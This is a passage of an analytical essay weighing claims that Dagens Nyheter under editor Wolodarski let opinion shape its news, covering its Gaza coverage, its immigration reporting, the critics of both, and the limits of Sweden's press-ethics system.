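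Within days DN published internal police reports showing that the police had known of such assaults in 2014 and 2015 and had not told the public. A senior officer told the paper that the police sometimes did not dare to say how things were because they thought it would help the Sweden Democrats, the anti-immigration party. He was admitting to the motive that Lundberg suspects in journalists, but in DN's case there is only the accusation, a denial and a five-month delay. Lack of confirmation explains why a newspaper would not print a tip in August, but it explains less well why the paper did not keep asking.

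### Gaza and the criticism from the left

The war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, falls entirely within Wolodarski's time as editor. Lundberg counts it among the subjects on which opinion affected DN's news. But the most specific complaint about Wolodarski comes from a former DN reporter who thinks Swedish newspapers reported far too little of what Israel was doing.

Urisman Otto (2026), in *Vi svenska journalister är medskyldiga till folkmordet i Gaza* ("We Swedish journalists are complicit in the genocide in Gaza"), writes that on 22 December 2023, in a chat shared by the whole newsroom, she asked Wolodarski for coverage in proportion to the deaths in Gaza and for persistent questioning of the Swedish government. At the time, according to a figure given at a United Nations briefing, a child was dying every ten minutes. She also quoted a journalism professor who said that international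 media had either ignored or badly misread the 1994 Rwandan genocide. She says many colleagues were asking for the same thing as she was. Israel rejects the charge of genocide.

She gives two pieces of evidence about the coverage:

- A search of a Swedish media archive for the artist Stina Wollter's name together with words beginning "antisemit" gave 363 hits between October 2023 and October 2025. Wollter had faced a storm of criticism over posts about the war on Instagram.
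- Doctors' testimony that Israeli snipers had shot children in Gaza was in the international press by April 2024. It took more than sixteen months to become news in Sweden, when the public broadcaster Sveriges Radio made a documentary.

The hits average one every two days for two years, which is a lot for one artist's Instagram posts. But they come from the whole Swedish press, including opinion pieces and articles that defended Wollter, and Urisman Otto compares their number with a delay, not with another count. A fair comparison would search the same archive for articles on children killed in Gaza and count only those in DN. Israel also kept foreign reporters from entering Gaza on their own, which made such testimony harder to check, although The Guardian, the BBC and The New York Times all reported it. Her evidence supports a complaint about Swedish journalism more strongly than one about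 Wolodarski, who appears in her account only as her boss and the recipient of the message.

DN could have reported too little on Gaza and also let opinion colour its news about immigration. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and criticism from both directions doesn't show that the paper has the balance right, though editors sometimes treat it as a sign that they do.

### Did anyone contradict DN?

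Lundberg excepts individual editorial writers at Svenska Dagbladet, Göteborgs-Posten and Expressen from the uniformity he describes. These are considerable exceptions, since the three newspapers are among the largest in the country and Expressen has the same owner as DN. Aftonbladet also opposed Wolodarski's side in the pandemic debate of March 2020, and that time the people accused of endangering society were those who agreed with him.

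Something similar had happened in December 2013, during his first year, when DN ran an advertisement for a book on immigration whose authors argued that the mainstream media were hiding uncomfortable statistics. According to The Local's *Swedes in uproar over 'xenophobic' book ad* (2013), the journalist Helle Klein called on DN to apologise, and other critics accused it of spreading right-wing populist propaganda. The political scientist Andreas Johansson Heinö said the advertisement was not xenophobic, and Wolodarski defended the decision to run it in an article of his own. An advertisement is not journalism, and DN was paid to print this one, but Wolodarski had the power to refuse it as responsible publisher, and an editor determined to keep such questions out of the public debate could have done so.

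By 2026 DN had organised opponents. That spring Kvartal, the online magazine that carries Arpi's podcast, ran a satirical campaign praising DN and the public broadcasters Sveriges Radio and Sveriges Television as "impartial" and "objective", meaning the opposite. According to The Conservative's *The New and Old Media* (2026), Orrenius, the reporter who had exposed the Roma register, responded that Kvartal was "pissing on" DN's serious work. Journalists from several right-wing outlets then defended Kvartal, and Orrenius said that he and his colleagues try to be objective but may not always succeed.

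The Conservative, an opinion site that sides with Kvartal, treats this admission as a defeat for DN, though it is a fairly ordinary one for a reporter to make. It also doesn't answer Lundberg and Kvartal's main accusation, that DN's mistakes and omissions mostly lean in the same direction.

Research on Swedish journalists gives that suspicion some basis. In a University of Gothenburg survey from 2011, 41 per cent of them preferred the Green Party, which had won about 7 per cent of the vote in the 2010 election. But Kent Asp, the professor behind the survey, also studied election coverage over several decades and found that the parties that received favourable coverage changed from one election to the next and did not follow the journalists' sympathies. Neither finding is about DN in particular. Researchers could test Lundberg's claim by taking a sample of events and comparing which ones DN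 and Svenska Dagbladet reported, how prominently, and whom they quoted.

Wolodarski defends his journalism more by appealing to a newspaper's duties than to neutrality. When he was appointed, he promised that DN would keep playing a leading part in public debate, and in 2024 he wrote that a newspaper has a central function in democracy. In *Så blev DN:s åsikter viktigare än sanningen* ("How DN's opinions became more important than the truth"), Cavling (2026) argues that this sense of mission is the problem, because unwritten rules easily come to matter more than the truth when a publisher believes he has a divine calling.

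Viggo Cavling says he saw this as a head of department at DN in the early 2000s. Wolodarski was then at most a young editorial writer, so Cavling is describing the paper Wolodarski joined, not the one he has run. The two failures Cavling picks out also date from before Wolodarski ran the paper. They are the apathetic children and the treatment of two doctors whom a court acquitted in 1988 of murdering a woman whose dismembered body police had found. Cavling says the culture section prepared the ground for both. He calls Lundberg's work honest and expects people to respect Wolodarski and the culture editor, Björn Wiman, less, but doesn't expect either to resign.

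These early readers were not neutral. Larsson was writing in the magazine of the book's publisher, and Arpi is a former editorial writer at Svenska Dagbladet, one of the few places where Lundberg thinks DN met any resistance. Their closeness to the book doesn't make them wrong, but their agreement adds little to the evidence in it.

### Polarisation and who causes it

The last step of Lundberg's argument, that DN helped to polarise Sweden, is the hardest to show. The Sweden Democrats grew from 5.7 per cent of the vote in 2010 to 20.5 per cent in 2022, and their supporters trust the large news organisations much less than other voters do. Both facts fit his account that people who felt shut out of the debate turned against those who had excluded them. But the party had already doubled its vote between 2006 and 2010, before Wolodarski was editor, and similar parties also grew in countries where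 DN is not read.

The influence could also run the other way, if politicians teach their voters to distrust journalists. The media scholars Peter Jakobsson and Fredrik Stiernstedt published *Nationens fiender* ("Enemies of the nation"), a book about populist media criticism at a time of democratic decline, in 2026. The review site dagensbok.com titled its review *”Kritik” med syftet att döda* (2026) ("'Criticism' with intent to kill"). The inverted commas distinguish attacks meant to destroy the press from those meant to improve it. Lundberg presents his as the second kind, since he asks for stronger media criticism and more variety of opinion. If defenders of DN answered him by calling all such criticism populist, they would be doing what he accuses them of in his fourth step.

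### What press ethics can decide

A person whom DN has treated badly can complain to the Media Ombudsman, under a voluntary system run by the Swedish media industry. This system is separate from the press law under which Wolodarski answers in court. Under the system's code, newspapers should report accurately, give people a chance to reply, respect their privacy and think carefully before naming them.

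The ombudsman examines the complaint and may try to get the newspaper to print a correction or a reply. If that doesn't settle it, the ombudsman either dismisses the complaint or passes it to the Media Ethics Council, which can censure the newspaper. A censured newspaper must publish the decision and pay a fee, but the complainant gets no damages.

The system is built to protect individuals from harm, so it can't judge whether a newspaper's choice of subjects is fair. A man whom DN wrongly named as a suspect could take his case to the ombudsman, but a reader who thought the paper had written too little about Gaza, or too much about racism, could not. The law also doesn't require DN to be impartial. Sveriges Radio and Sveriges Television must be, and a state review board can find that a programme has broken that duty. Kvartal's campaign mocked all three together without making this distinction.
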